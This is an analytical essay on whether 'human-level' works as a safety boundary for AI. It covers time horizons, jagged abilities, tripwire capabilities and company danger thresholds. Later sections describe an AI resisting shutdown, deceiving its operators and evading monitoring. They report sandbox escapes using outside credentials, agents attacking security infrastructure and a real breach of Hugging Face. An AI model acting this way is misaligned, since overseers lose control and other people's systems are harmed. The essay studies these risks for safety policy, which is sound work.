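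The human baseline also depends on time and tools. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues suggest that testers compare a self-driving car with a person driving a car that has modern driver-assistance technology, because that is the realistic alternative. METR generally gives people and AI agents the same instructions and tools, and neither the people nor the agents know the project beforehand. A "two-hour task" is therefore one that would take a new hire or freelancer two hours, and someone who already knew the code might finish much sooner.

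Ngo limits the humans' time but not the AI's. A commenter objected that the physicist Edward Witten could in one second answer questions that no AI could answer at all, because he had spent years thinking about string theory. Ngo thought it unfair to choose questions that one expert had already studied, and replied that an AI could also set questions that no person could answer in a second. The dispute is about what counts as preparation, since the time limit covers neither an expert's years of study nor a model's training, which both happen before the test.

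### How often a system has to succeed

METR works out time horizons mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks. As it explains on the page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it pays skilled professionals to attempt most of the tasks and records how long the successful ones take. It then fits a curve to each model's results. If $t$ is the time that skilled people need for a task, the model's chance of success is

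$$P(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here $h$ is the 50% time horizon, since $P$ is one half when $t = h$. The parameter $\beta$ measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

In December 2025 METR published results for Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's latest model, on its original suite of tasks. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives the model's time horizon as 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success and 27 minutes at 80%. Raising the required success rate from 50% to 80% therefore makes the horizon almost eleven times shorter. The two figures imply a $\beta$ of about 0.58.

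METR says some work is worth automating only at a success rate of 98% or more. Extrapolating the same curve would put Opus 4.5's 98% horizon at about 22 seconds, but METR doesn't publish horizons at such high reliability. It estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly varied tasks in each range of lengths. Even the 80% figure is not an independent measurement, because METR's curve has too few parameters to fit its top, middle and bottom separately.

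Anyone setting a safety limit has to consider low success rates, because an attacker who can make many attempts needs only one to succeed. Tasks that a model completes one time in five may therefore matter more than those it completes four times in five. On the curve for Opus 4.5, the 20% horizon is about 52 hours. This is also an extrapolation, since the original suite had only 14 tasks of eight hours or longer.

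On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A 50% success rate therefore doesn't mean that it has an even chance on every task, and retrying would help only with the mixed third. GPT-5's abilities are jagged even within this range of task lengths, and a single time horizon doesn't show that.

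The published numbers are also less precise than they look. METR's 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.5's 50% horizon ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. In January, METR (2026) moved to a larger task suite, which raised the estimates for Opus 4.5 from 289 to 320 minutes and for GPT-5 from 138 to 214 minutes. In March, METR (2026) described a correction that cut the horizons of recent models by up to 20%. By May, newer models had reached the limit of what the suite could measure, and METR warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

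People also fail at long tasks. METR's human testers have only a 22% chance of finishing a 16-hour task, according to a curve fitted to their results. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* therefore proposes comparing a model with people's actual reliability at each task length, and counting it as human-level up to the length where people become more reliable. By this measure, GPT-5 is at least as reliable as METR's testers on tasks of up to about 4.5 hours, roughly twice its 50% horizon.

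For Opus 4.5, the same calculation gives the figure in the title of *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)*, which is more than 800,000 years. The model's success rate falls almost as fast as the testers' as tasks get longer, so the two curves cross only at an absurdly long task length. METR has acknowledged that its testers had weak incentives to finish the long tasks. If well-motivated people would do about twice as well on the longest ones, Opus 4.5's figure drops to 35.9 minutes. The two calculations differ only in their assumption about how hard the testers tried.

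### Average, floor and ceiling

Suppose someone settles all these questions and scores a system on a list of abilities. As before, $z_i$ is the system's distance from the human average on ability $i$, in human standard deviations. "Human-level" can then mean at least three things:

- **Average reading:** the system's mean score is about zero. Strength in one ability makes up for weakness in another.
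- **Floor reading:** the system is at least as good as the reference humans at everything on the list, so $\min_i z_i \geq 0$.
- **Ceiling reading:** the system is no better than the reference humans at anything on the list, so $\max_i z_i \leq c$.

The limit $c$ determines which humans set the ceiling. If $c = 0$, about half of all people exceed the limit on any given ability. If $c = 1$, about 16% do.

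Four imaginary systems, each scored on the same five abilities, show how far these readings diverge.

| System | Scores | Mean | Average reading | Floor reading | Ceiling of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | passes | passes | passes |
| B | 3, 2, −1, −1, −3 | 0 | passes | fails | fails |
| C | 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 2 | fails | passes | fails |
| D | 3, −3, −3, −3, −3 | −1.8 | fails | fails | fails |

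A is the only system that passes all three tests, and no existing AI model resembles it. B has the same mean as A, but at its best ability it outperforms about 99.9% of people. If that ability is breaking into computers, judging B by its average hides the fact that matters most for safety. D is worse than almost everyone at four of the five abilities and would look harmless in most demonstrations, but its fifth ability is as strong as B's best.

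If the average reading meant "at least as good as people on average", C would pass that as well. C outperforms about 98% of people at each ability, so each one is within the human range. But if the five abilities were statistically independent, only about one person in 160 million would equal or exceed C on all of them. Human abilities tend to go together, so the actual number of such people would be higher, but it would soon fall to zero as more unrelated specialities were added.

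Genewein and colleagues similarly say that a system at human-expert level, but not above it, across a broad set of tasks would arguably already be a form of superintelligence. Such a system could stay within a limit set at expert level for each ability. Raising the limit in the table from 1 to 2 would let C through, even though hardly any human institution has ever dealt with someone like C.

People often fail these tests too. If the five abilities are again assumed to be independent, only about 3% of people are at or above average in all five, and about 42% stay below a ceiling of 1 in all five. That ceiling would exclude more than half of the familiar agents it is meant to describe. A designer could raise it to admit nearly everyone, but that would also admit more systems like C.

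### Contests in a single domain

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of advanced AI since the early 2000s, uses a set of terms to compare an AI with the people who build or operate it, one domain at a time. An AI is "par-human" in a domain if it would sometimes win and sometimes lose a contest with those people. Most of his examples come from board games.

| Term | How the AI compares with people | Example |
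|---|---|---|
| Strictly infrahuman | Can do nothing that they can't | Computer chess in 1966, against a master |
| Infrahuman | Is weaker, but has some surprising moves | Computer chess in 1986 |
| Par-human | Sometimes wins and sometimes loses | Chess on a home computer in 1991, against a strong amateur |
| High-human | Performs as well as exceptionally able people | Computer chess just before 1996 |
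| Superhuman | Always wins | Computer chess in 2006 |
| Efficient | Gains nothing from human advice | Computer chess in about 2016 |
| Strongly superhuman | Is far ahead, sometimes in ways people don't understand | Speed at arithmetic |
| Optimal | Plays perfectly | Checkers in 2007 |

A system doesn't have to pass through these stages in order. Anyone can learn to play noughts and crosses perfectly, so optimal play there isn't superhuman. A program might be strongly superhuman without being efficient if it shocks human masters in most games but still occasionally makes a move they can see is wrong.

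Yudkowsky linked the terms to what an AI's operators can safely assume. If the AI is strictly infrahuman, they needn't expect its tactics to surprise them. If it is infrahuman but not strictly so, a tactic may surprise them but the AI's overall performance won't. Once it is par-human, they can't rely on winning, and once it is superhuman, they may be unable to predict what it will do. On this view, a plan that depends on people winning every time needs a capability ceiling below human level, because the plan has already failed when the AI reaches that level.

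A standardised score gives a system's rank among people, which isn't enough to determine whether the system is par-human. That term describes how contests turn out, which also depends on how much luck they involve. A player with a $z$ of 1, one standard deviation above the average, would beat an average opponent far more reliably at chess than in a single hand of poker.

### Definitions of AGI are mostly floors

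In 2023, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues set out a framework with five levels of performance. An "emerging" system equals or slightly exceeds an unskilled person. A "competent" system reaches at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults, an "expert" system at least the 90th, and an "exceptional" system at least the 99th. A "superhuman" system outperforms everyone. A general system is assigned a level if it reaches that level on most cognitive tasks, including learning new skills. Morris and colleagues placed ChatGPT at "emerging" in September 2023.

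Morris and colleagues describe each level as a minimum, and say that a competent AGI may be superhuman at some tasks. A system must meet the minimum on most of the listed tasks, but can fall short on some and exceed it by any amount on others. The framework also classes every system as either narrow or general. *Defining AI Agents* reports that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel objected to this and proposed five levels of generality instead, up to a system that can do the whole range of human cognitive tasks. Their scale measures how many of the listed tasks a system meets the minimum on, and also sets no upper limit on performance.

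Ngo's definition sets a minimum level of performance for a given time limit. A system is a $t$-AGI if it beats most human experts on most cognitive tasks when the experts have time $t$ for each task. A one-second AGI has to recognise objects and judge whether sentences are grammatical. A one-hour AGI has to sit exams and do most tasks in office jobs, and a one-year AGI has to do basically everything. Ngo extends the idea to groups by defining a $(t, n)$-AGI as a system that beats any $n$ people working together for time $t$. He typically thinks of superintelligence as a system that outdoes eight billion people working together for a year.

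This is much more demanding than a METR time horizon of the same length. A model with a one-hour horizon at 50% completes about half of the one-hour tasks in a largely technical set, whereas a one-hour AGI has to beat most experts at most kinds of mental work. Length is also an imperfect guide to difficulty. One commenter thought that AI might soon summarise a 10,000-page book, which would take a person a month, but that language models could not do a month of original research on a new laser sensor. Ngo agreed that AI would not master all one-month tasks at once, though he expected it to master them closer together than one would otherwise think.

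Other definitions have the same form. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists several, including "high-level machine intelligence", which can do most human professions at least as well as a typical person, and AI that matches or exceeds the best professionals at virtually all cognitive tasks. Hendrycks and colleagues require a system to match or exceed a well-educated adult. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) collects seven definitions from researchers and companies. Most set a minimum standard, a few measure how well a system learns or achieves goals, and none has an upper limit. Genewein and colleagues expect the first AGI to be superhuman at many tasks from the start, because current models already are.

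A safety boundary needs a ceiling, because a system can fall short of a floor and still exceed the ceiling on some abilities. System D, for example, is below the floor on four abilities and above the ceiling on the fifth. So neither GPT-5's total of 57% nor a company's statement that its model is not yet AGI is evidence that a model has no spikes.

The evidence needed is different too. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues note that it is enough to find tasks that people can typically do and a system can't to show that the system is not an AGI at a given level. Showing that a system has exceeded a ceiling requires finding a task that it does better than the ceiling allows, and its failures on other tasks are irrelevant. For instance, GPT-6 Astra's trouble with moving a sofa around a corner is no evidence about its ability to break into a network.

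Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues recognized that a system's overall level could mislead people about its safety. They warned that a system that gained strong knowledge of chemical engineering before strong ethical reasoning might be dangerous, and recommended that developers publish the mixture of levels for each model. Even so, they associated the most extreme risks mainly with their two highest levels. A general system whose overall level is only "emerging" could also have this dangerous combination of abilities.

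Conjecture's proposal needs both a minimum and a maximum level of ability. A cognitive emulation that speeds up alignment research has to be at least as good as a competent researcher at that work, and no better than people at whatever would make it dangerous. A developer can set these limits separately unless the useful and dangerous abilities are the same or closely linked, in which case the system's ability has to fall within a narrow range.

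### What a calculator shows about ceilings

A safety boundary that forbids exceeding humans at any ability would rule out a pocket calculator, which multiplies ten-digit numbers faster and more accurately than any person. It would also rule out Google's search engine, which has surpassed every individual's recall of facts for at least a decade, according to *Pathways to AGI*. Such a boundary is useless for deciding which AI systems are safe.

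Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues put calculator software at level 0, labelled "No AI", even though it beats everyone at arithmetic. But exempting calculators because they are not AI doesn't make an unrestricted ceiling workable, since almost any AI system can run a calculator. Giving the reference humans a calculator too removes the spike in arithmetic, but then someone has to decide which other tools they get. If those tools include the best software for breaking into computers, the ceiling on hacking rises too.

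A usable ceiling therefore has to name the abilities it limits, and the choice of abilities depends on the harm it is meant to prevent. For example, a rule might require that a system, given 40 hours, break into no more of a specified set of test networks than the median professional security tester did in 2026 with the same time and tools. A calculator would meet this requirement even though it is far better than people at arithmetic. If the rule covers several abilities, the system has to stay within the limit for each one.

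A ceiling on named abilities protects only against the harms that its designers foresaw. Conjecture hoped that staying in the human range would also protect people from dangers that nobody had thought of, much as an ordinary colleague is unlikely to have an undiscovered superpower.

### Whether to drop the term

Several writers prefer to avoid the term "human-level". Yudkowsky argued that it wrongly suggests a human balance of abilities, as though an AI that talked about as well as a person would also do arithmetic about as well. He noticed that using the term tends to derail discussions, because someone interrupts to point out that AIs won't have that balance. People also use "human-level" as a synonym for general intelligence, although programs have equalled or surpassed humans in many domains without being general.

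*Taboo "human-level intelligence"*, a forum post, argues that the phrase leads people to misjudge danger. They may dismiss an AI because it can't invent a salsa recipe or because the best human players still beat it at the board game *Diplomacy*, but an AI can be dangerous without being a great composer or art historian. If human-level means being the best at everything, "then no human has human-level intelligence". The post also says the phrase may make people think of consciousness, which an AI doesn't need to be dangerous.

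In *The Relativity of AGI*, Majumdar (2026) argues that the word "human" doesn't fix a standard of comparison, because people differ by education, culture and access to tools. He adds that people aren't general problem-solvers, since they fail at large-scale arithmetic and do well at tasks their surroundings have prepared them for. He concludes that "human-level intelligence" is "a sociological comparison" and can't define a theoretical property. In his mathematical scheme, a claim about AGI has to specify a family of tasks, how often each task comes up, a measure of performance and a resource budget.

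This is a strong objection to using "human-level" without further definition in a theorem, but a weaker one to using human comparisons in a rule. Courts ask what a reasonable person would have done, and driving examiners ask whether a candidate is competent. These sociological comparisons work because statutes, precedents and examiners' manuals fill in the details. Majumdar's scheme is a good guide to the details a capability limit would need.

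Goldfeder and colleagues object to human generality as a goal. Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the greatest chess player ever, is good at chess only by human standards. They think AI researchers should aim instead for systems that quickly learn to exceed people at important tasks. Their argument has little force against a safety boundary. Conjecture chose human abilities because people are used to them, and that reason holds even if those abilities aren't general and machines could exceed them.

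Ajeya Cotra, who writes about the future of AI, tries to avoid the related term "AGI". In early 2026, she disagreed in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence with the commentator Dean Ball's claim that Claude Opus 4.5 met OpenAI's definition. Her reason was that it couldn't yet run a vending machine profitably, but she found the argument uninteresting. She prefers to forecast when AI systems could maintain and copy themselves indefinitely if every human suddenly died. People can picture that event, but they interpret phrases such as "virtually all" and "cognitive tasks" in very different ways.

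The argument for keeping the phrase is that people need some shorthand. One reader of *Taboo "human-level intelligence"* had always taken it to mean the human average. Another used it for performance between the 10th and 100th percentile on the tasks under discussion, and thought it useful for imagining systems that are neither obviously below nor obviously above people overall. The post's author replied that risk doesn't suddenly jump when a system becomes smarter than half of humanity, any more than it does at an IQ of 95 or 107.

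Genewein and colleagues give the best defence of a loose definition. They use "AGI" for roughly median human performance on most cognitive tasks, and "superintelligence" for systems that outperform large groups of experts at virtually everything. They treat intelligence as a continuum, and these two points on it are so far apart that they can discuss how AI might get from one to the other without defining either precisely. That works for a forecast, but a rule about which systems a company may release has to distinguish between systems with similar capabilities. "Human-level" is too vague for this unless the rule also specifies the people, tasks and conditions.

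## Which capabilities make a system dangerous

Limiting specific abilities requires a list of the ones that make a system dangerous. Lists of human abilities are a poor substitute, because psychologists made them to describe how people differ from one another. On the scale that Hendrycks and colleagues used for GPT-5, hearing counts for as much as reasoning about new problems, but being unable to process sound doesn't make a model less able to help someone make a weapon. Tests designed for people also omit skills that no person has, such as holding ten thousand conversations at once.

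A capability is danger-relevant if an increase in it makes a specified serious harm more likely. Whether it does depends on the world as well as on the AI system. Karnofsky (2024) points out in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* that the danger from AI advice on biological weapons depends partly on how well societies control access to key materials and technologies, such as DNA synthesis. Better controls could make a capability much less dangerous without any change in the model.

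*Where are the red lines for AI?* warns against judging danger by an "anthropomorphic benchmark". Terms such as "artificial general intelligence" seem to imply that AI becomes dangerous only once it can solve problems in general at least as well as people do. Ideally, according to the post, people could recognise a planned system as dangerous before anyone builds it, and its developers would then have to prove that their containment is fail-safe. This requires knowing in advance which capabilities to look for.

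### Absolute and relative thresholds

Yudkowsky divided the capabilities that make an AI dangerous into those with absolute thresholds and those with relative ones. An absolute threshold matters regardless of where humans fall on the same scale, according to *Advanced agent properties*, an entry on Arbital, a website where he explained AI alignment. A relative threshold depends on how the system compares with people.

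Resistance to being switched off illustrates absolute thresholds. According to Yudkowsky, an AI would try to stop people from switching it off if it had two capabilities. The first is strategic awareness, which means the AI knows that it runs on a computer, that the computer has an off switch, and that it is less likely to achieve its goals if someone uses the switch. The second is planning across domains, which means the AI can work backwards from a goal to the actions that would achieve it, even when those actions require different kinds of knowledge.

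A system with only the first capability could correctly answer questions about its off switch but would do nothing about it. One with only the second might plan a marketing campaign very well without ever considering the switch. A system with both has a reason to interfere with the switch, however well or badly it draws, rhymes or does arithmetic. A system could therefore pose this problem even if it is worse than most adults on average, whereas Deep Blue did not pose it despite being better than every adult at chess.

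Arbital compares narrow programs to bees, which build hives, and beavers, which build dams. Neither can look at the other's work and build a stronger dam out of honeycomb. Planning an escape from a computer would take that kind of combination, since the AI would have to connect facts about its hardware, the internet and the people trying to stop it. But an AI might understand roughly that programmers have power over it well before it knew those details, so the first signs of trouble could come from a system that can't yet do much about its situation.

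When Yudkowsky wrote the entry, he thought that existing algorithms were nowhere near resisting shutdown. Some strategic awareness is visible now. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Anthropic's newest models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, said more often than any other recent Claude model that they suspected they were being tested. A model that suspects this has some information about its circumstances, but its awareness is weaker than in the off-switch example because the suspicion doesn't show that the model has goals that a shutdown would frustrate.

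Some absolute thresholds involve a single field, so one large spike in ability could make a system dangerous. Arbital says that an AI able to design proteins and solve the engineering problems on the way to molecular machines would have potentially decisive capabilities "regardless of its other cognitive performance levels".

Relative thresholds often concern what people can foresee. In a domain with many possible strategies, an AI may consider options its overseers never thought of. In harder cases, they might not recognise its solution even if someone described it, much as an eleventh-century engineer could not have understood the plans for an air conditioner. Human psychology is such a domain, because nobody knows all its rules. An AI that modelled people realistically could work out what its operators hoped to see and arrange to show it to them, or manipulate people outside the laboratory.

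Modelling other minds involves both an absolute and a relative threshold. An AI crosses the absolute one once it has even a crude model of other agents, which is enough to realise that its programmers might get in its way. It crosses the relative one when it can deceive those programmers, which depends on how good they are at spotting deception. Testers can look for a crude model of other agents without collecting any human scores. To test for successful deception, they need to know how well the AI's actual operators spot deception, rather than how well a representative sample of adults does.

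A reader of the entry complained that Yudkowsky switched between focusing on extremely powerful agents and placing most of the difficulty at intermediate levels, where AI is better than people at some tasks and worse at others. The reader also doubted most of his predictions about which tasks would be easy for AI, and preferred controls that would work across a wide range of capabilities. The history of jagged systems supports this preference. Few people would have guessed that AI would do research mathematics before it could reliably move a sofa around a corner on a screen, so it would be unwise to rely on a forecast of which dangerous threshold AI will cross first.

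### Human level as a proxy

"Human-level" becomes a worse proxy for danger as AI systems get closer to the dangerous thresholds. It would still be a useful warning if systems tended to cross those thresholds at about the time they matched people in general, much as a minimum driving age is a proxy for judgement.

"Human-level" works as a safety boundary while a system is far from every dangerous capability. A program that can only sort photographs is well below human level and can't help anyone make a weapon. But abilities improve at different rates. By the time a system first reaches human level at every skill that some harm requires, it will probably be far above people at a few of those skills and still below them at many skills unrelated to the harm.

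Suppose that a harm requires three abilities and a test of human level covers twenty. A system scores two standard deviations above the human average on the three, and one below it on the other seventeen. Its mean score is

$$\frac{3 \times 2 + 17 \times (-1)}{20} = -0.55$$

The test puts the system below human level, even though it has everything the harm requires. If its developers improved the other seventeen abilities, the score would rise a lot, but the danger from this harm would not change.

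A system's failure at some human skill is therefore reassuring only if that skill is connected to the harm. A program doesn't need to understand emotions to win at the strategy game *StarCraft*. A program may not even need the skills that people use for the same task. Early champion chess computers probably had worse intuition than the grandmasters they beat, but made up for it by searching through far more moves.

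The proxy can also give a warning too early, because human level is not sufficient for the harm. A single AI researcher that matched a human one in skill, speed and cost would speed up research about as much as one more employee. Large effects would require AI to do something better than people, such as combining a wider range of knowledge or running in many cheap copies. Human level is not necessary either, because research could speed up sharply before AI can do all of it, if AI assistants help people remove the remaining obstacles to full automation.

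One could accept most of this and still defend "human-level AI" as a familiar shorthand that policy discussions can make more specific as researchers learn which capabilities matter for an AI takeover. The term is reasonable for introducing the subject to the public, but a company deciding whether to release a model already needs a specific account of those capabilities.

Morris and colleagues offer a better reason to track general ability. They think a rising general level makes dangerous spikes more likely, because specialised skills have more to build on. They also note that a complex attack usually takes reasoning, coding and specialist knowledge together, so they think models with a low general level are less likely to do serious damage, even if they are strong in a few areas. They support this with argument rather than data. If they are right, a rise in general ability is a reason to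 test more often for particular dangers, but a low general score can't rule those dangers out.

### Tripwire capabilities

Karnofsky tried to say which capabilities developers should test for under "if-then commitments". In these commitments, a company promises to have specified protections in place if a model has a certain capability, and to delay the model if those protections are missing. He called that capability a tripwire. By December 2024 Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had all published frameworks of this type, but they gave little explanation of how they had chosen their tripwires.

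Karnofsky proposed five criteria. There has to be a plausible account of how the capability would lead to harm. The protections have to be difficult enough to need preparation, since a company can adopt easy ones straight away. The potential damage has to be very high, which he put at a non-trivial chance of more than $100 billion or a substantial chance of more than $10 billion. The capability has to be described clearly enough for someone to design a demanding test around it. Finally, the capability has to be one that might appear fairly soon.

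The damage criterion takes account of how society would respond. An AI that was very good at fraud might not meet it, because banks would react to the first incidents by investing in better detection, perhaps with the same AI. Karnofsky was left with six tripwires:

- advising a person with a college education but no relevant expertise as well as a human expert could, so that the person would have a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophic chemical or biological weapon;
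- raising several moderately resourced state weapons programmes to the level that a well-resourced team of top experts could reach in 2023;
- raising a moderately resourced state's remote cyber operations to the level of the best intelligence services;
- greatly speeding up the discovery or exploitation of valuable new software flaws;
- greatly increasing the effect that professional persuaders get for each dollar they spend;
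- doing all the work of the main research teams at a top AI company for a similar cost, or by any other means making AI progress much faster than it was from 2022 to 2024.

Human performance appears throughout this list, but the people used for comparison differ from item to item, and none is an average adult. Karnofsky mainly chose capabilities that some humans already have, to keep the list from becoming too speculative. He then asked what would happen if developers could copy a system with those abilities and give it to many users.

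The first tripwire is especially hard to handle with a limit based on human level. An AI that advises only as well as a human expert stays within a limit set at expert level. The danger from existing experts is kept down by how few people have the expertise and how few of those want to use it for an attack. If such an AI were widely available, the expertise would no longer be scarce, even though the AI would be no better than those experts.

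The persuasion tripwire shows how a system could be dangerous while performing worse than people. If an AI changed a third as many minds per conversation as a professional campaigner, but each conversation cost a hundredth as much, it would change about 33 times as many minds for the same money. A test that compared only single conversations would rank it well below human level.

Karnofsky wanted each tripwire to have a "limit eval", the hardest relevant test that testers could run in practice. For the first tripwire, an AI might have to guide an amateur through a harmless laboratory task as difficult as producing a weapon. For the second, he cited as a precedent the Nth Country Experiment, in which Lawrence Livermore Laboratory asked new physics PhDs to design a nuclear weapon without classified information. A model that passed a limit eval might still lack the real capability, but no harder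 practical test could show this, so Karnofsky thought developers should arguably assume a strong possibility that the model had the capability.

He described the list as a sketch and was least sure about the cyber items. The 2017 NotPetya attack caused an estimated $10 billion in damage, but many years pass without a comparable attack, and AI that finds software flaws also helps people fix them. Nevertheless, cyber capabilities were the reason OpenAI first declared a model to be at the highest danger level.

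### Five harms and what to compare them with

The table adapts these ideas to five kinds of harm. The last column gives the comparison that bears most directly on each.

| Harm | Capabilities that matter | Compare the system with |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | Finding and exploiting software flaws; carrying out long operations without help | Defenders' ability to fix flaws and detect intruders, and what attackers can do without AI |
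| Biological or chemical weapons | Expert advice that a novice can put into practice; for new weapons, the skills of a team of top experts | The same attacker with books and search engines but no AI |
| Manipulation | Modelling a listener and adapting to them, cheaply and for many people | The listener's ability to resist, and the cost of the same effect with human persuaders |
| Automated AI research | Writing code, running experiments and choosing what to try next | The speed and cost of research by people without AI |
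| Acting outside human control | Strategic awareness, planning across domains, and avoiding or outpacing monitoring | The operators' ability to notice and stop the system |

A high score on a hacking test can be less alarming when defenders have already used AI to find and fix bugs. According to Help Net Security, Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 publicly known software vulnerabilities, compared with 81.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 without its safeguards. Mozilla has used Claude models throughout 2026 to strengthen its Firefox browser, and one of its engineers said that each round left fewer and subtler bugs to find. An attacker who obtained Mythos 5.2 after those rounds would gain less against Firefox than against software that nobody had checked.

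For AI research, a threshold based on matching a complete human researcher may come too late. Morris and colleagues cite evidence that engineering work is a major bottleneck in machine learning research. A model that is unusually good at coding could therefore speed up the research even if its own ideas were poor. Karnofsky's tripwire covers this case because it also includes faster progress "by any mechanism".

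The last row is unusual because a system's behaviour matters as well as its capabilities. Anthropic tested its models in more than 1,800 scenarios inside a deliberately weakened sandbox, an environment meant to isolate them, and made most of the tasks impossible to solve without escaping. Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. Yet Mozilla found Mythos 5.2 roughly twice as good as Mythos 5.1 at discovering vulnerabilities, the kind of work that escaping might require.

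OpenAI found a similar difference between two of its models. *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a test the company devised after agents running a cyber evaluation compromised the systems of another company, Hugging Face. The test gave models very hard tasks and a chance to attack the surrounding security infrastructure instead. Without production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack it in 56% of simulations, while GPT-6 Astra, the stronger model, never tried.

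Good behaviour in such tests isn't evidence that a model lacks the capability. It also may not be good evidence of how the model will behave elsewhere. Anthropic says that its newest models' suspicion of being tested makes their behaviour in real settings harder to predict. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) begins its case about misaligned models by claiming that they are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, but lists as a limitation that those capabilities may be stronger than the company believes. How well a model can act covertly depends on how it is monitored, because the same action may escape one monitoring system and trigger another.

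### How companies set their thresholds

AI companies mostly define danger by the harm a model could add. Anthropic's early policy, as Karnofsky quotes it, measured the increase in risk relative to what people could already do with search engines and textbooks. In Google's early framework, the test was whether a model would increase a non-expert's ability to cause severe harm "compared to other means".

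The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two main danger levels. A model is High if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and Critical if it could open up new ones. In cybersecurity, a model is High if it removes bottlenecks that now limit the scale of attacks. It can do this by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or by automating the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in practice.

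A model is Critical if it can find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems, and develop working exploits for them, without human intervention. It is also Critical if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets given only a general goal.

Both levels are defined by the strength of the target's defences and how little help the system needs, without reference to typical adults, professional hackers or general intelligence. This is close to the comparison in the first row of the table.

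OpenAI first treated a model as High in cybersecurity in February 2026 and declared Astra Critical on 1 September. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test based on known vulnerabilities. Because the model might have seen some of the answers in training, OpenAI built another test from 20 flaws disclosed more recently, and Astra did much better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol. Expert assessors also found that Astra could compromise a well-protected browser and gain full control of an operating system from an ordinary user account. These are OpenAI's evaluations of its own product, though a company has little commercial reason to exaggerate a danger that forces it to restrict access.

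By OpenAI's standard, a model became critically dangerous in one domain while ordinary people could still beat it at simple spatial puzzles. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced a broad release two days later, with stronger protections against harmful cyber use. A Critical rating triggers stricter safeguards but does not by itself forbid release.

The levels may change. Constantin (2026) reported in August, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that OpenAI was revising the framework after Astra came close to the Critical level. She put the overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20% of computing power.

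Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it could significantly help people with a basic technical education make and use known types of weapon. CB-2 covers help to more capable people with novel weapons that could do far more damage than past catastrophes. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic said that the model without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, but judged that it had not crossed CB-2. By August, according to its risk report, the company had changed its thresholds for novel weapons and automated AI research.

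CB-1 and CB-2 differ in both the weapon and who receives the help. A model might greatly increase what a novice can do but add nothing to a specialist's work, or it might give a specialist useful advice that a novice couldn't use. Ranking the model against human biologists wouldn't show how much it could help either of them.

Measuring the harm a model adds can understate the danger when the baseline moves. If several companies have already released models that give dangerous advice, another adds little, and each company could truthfully report a small increase while the total danger grew. Using a baseline from a fixed date avoids this problem. Karnofsky did this when he specified the abilities of experts in 2023 and the pace of AI progress from 2022 to 2024.

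In November 2026 OpenAI proposed something closer to a general human-level boundary. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, and president, Greg Brockman, called for limits on how far superintelligence may exceed people, and said these limits could rise as safeguards and human capabilities improve. They argued that people could lose control of even a fully aligned system if it went far beyond what they understand. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that Altman and Brockman favour perplexity as the main measure, alongside other evaluations, and call it their closest approximation to a model's IQ.

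Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If $p_i$ is the probability that the model gave to the piece of text that actually came next at position $i$, its perplexity over $N$ pieces is

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i\right)$$

A model that always gave the right continuation a probability of one in eight would have a perplexity of 8, and a lower perplexity is better. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity figures are hard to compare between laboratories and miss improvements from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI's published figures come from its internal code, so outsiders can't verify them.

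Perplexity also averages over all the text in the test, so a large gain in one dangerous speciality might hardly affect it, just as one spike hardly affects a long jaggedness profile. As a safety boundary, perplexity would have most of the faults of a single human-level score.

The proposal looks more sensible as a way to decide when to stop and check. News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that the first threshold would focus on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. A general measure would then determine when to check, and a comparison with the operators would determine whether the developer may continue. Morris and colleagues gave general ability much the same role, as an early warning.

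### Results for cyberattacks, persuasion and biology

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has built a simulated company network in which a complete attack takes 32 steps. It estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. In April 2026 it reported that Claude Mythos Preview had completed the whole attack in three of ten attempts, which no earlier model had done. The model completed 22 steps on average. In May the institute reported that a later version of the model had succeeded in six of ten attempts. The first successes mattered more than this improvement, because an attacker can keep trying until an attempt works.

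This happened before AI had reached general human parity, when the leading models still scored far below humans on ARC-AGI-3. But no defenders were watching the network, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. The result therefore shows that AI could take over a small, poorly defended network by itself. It is much weaker evidence that AI could take over the network of a company whose security staff would notice the intrusion at the fifth step and disconnect the machine.

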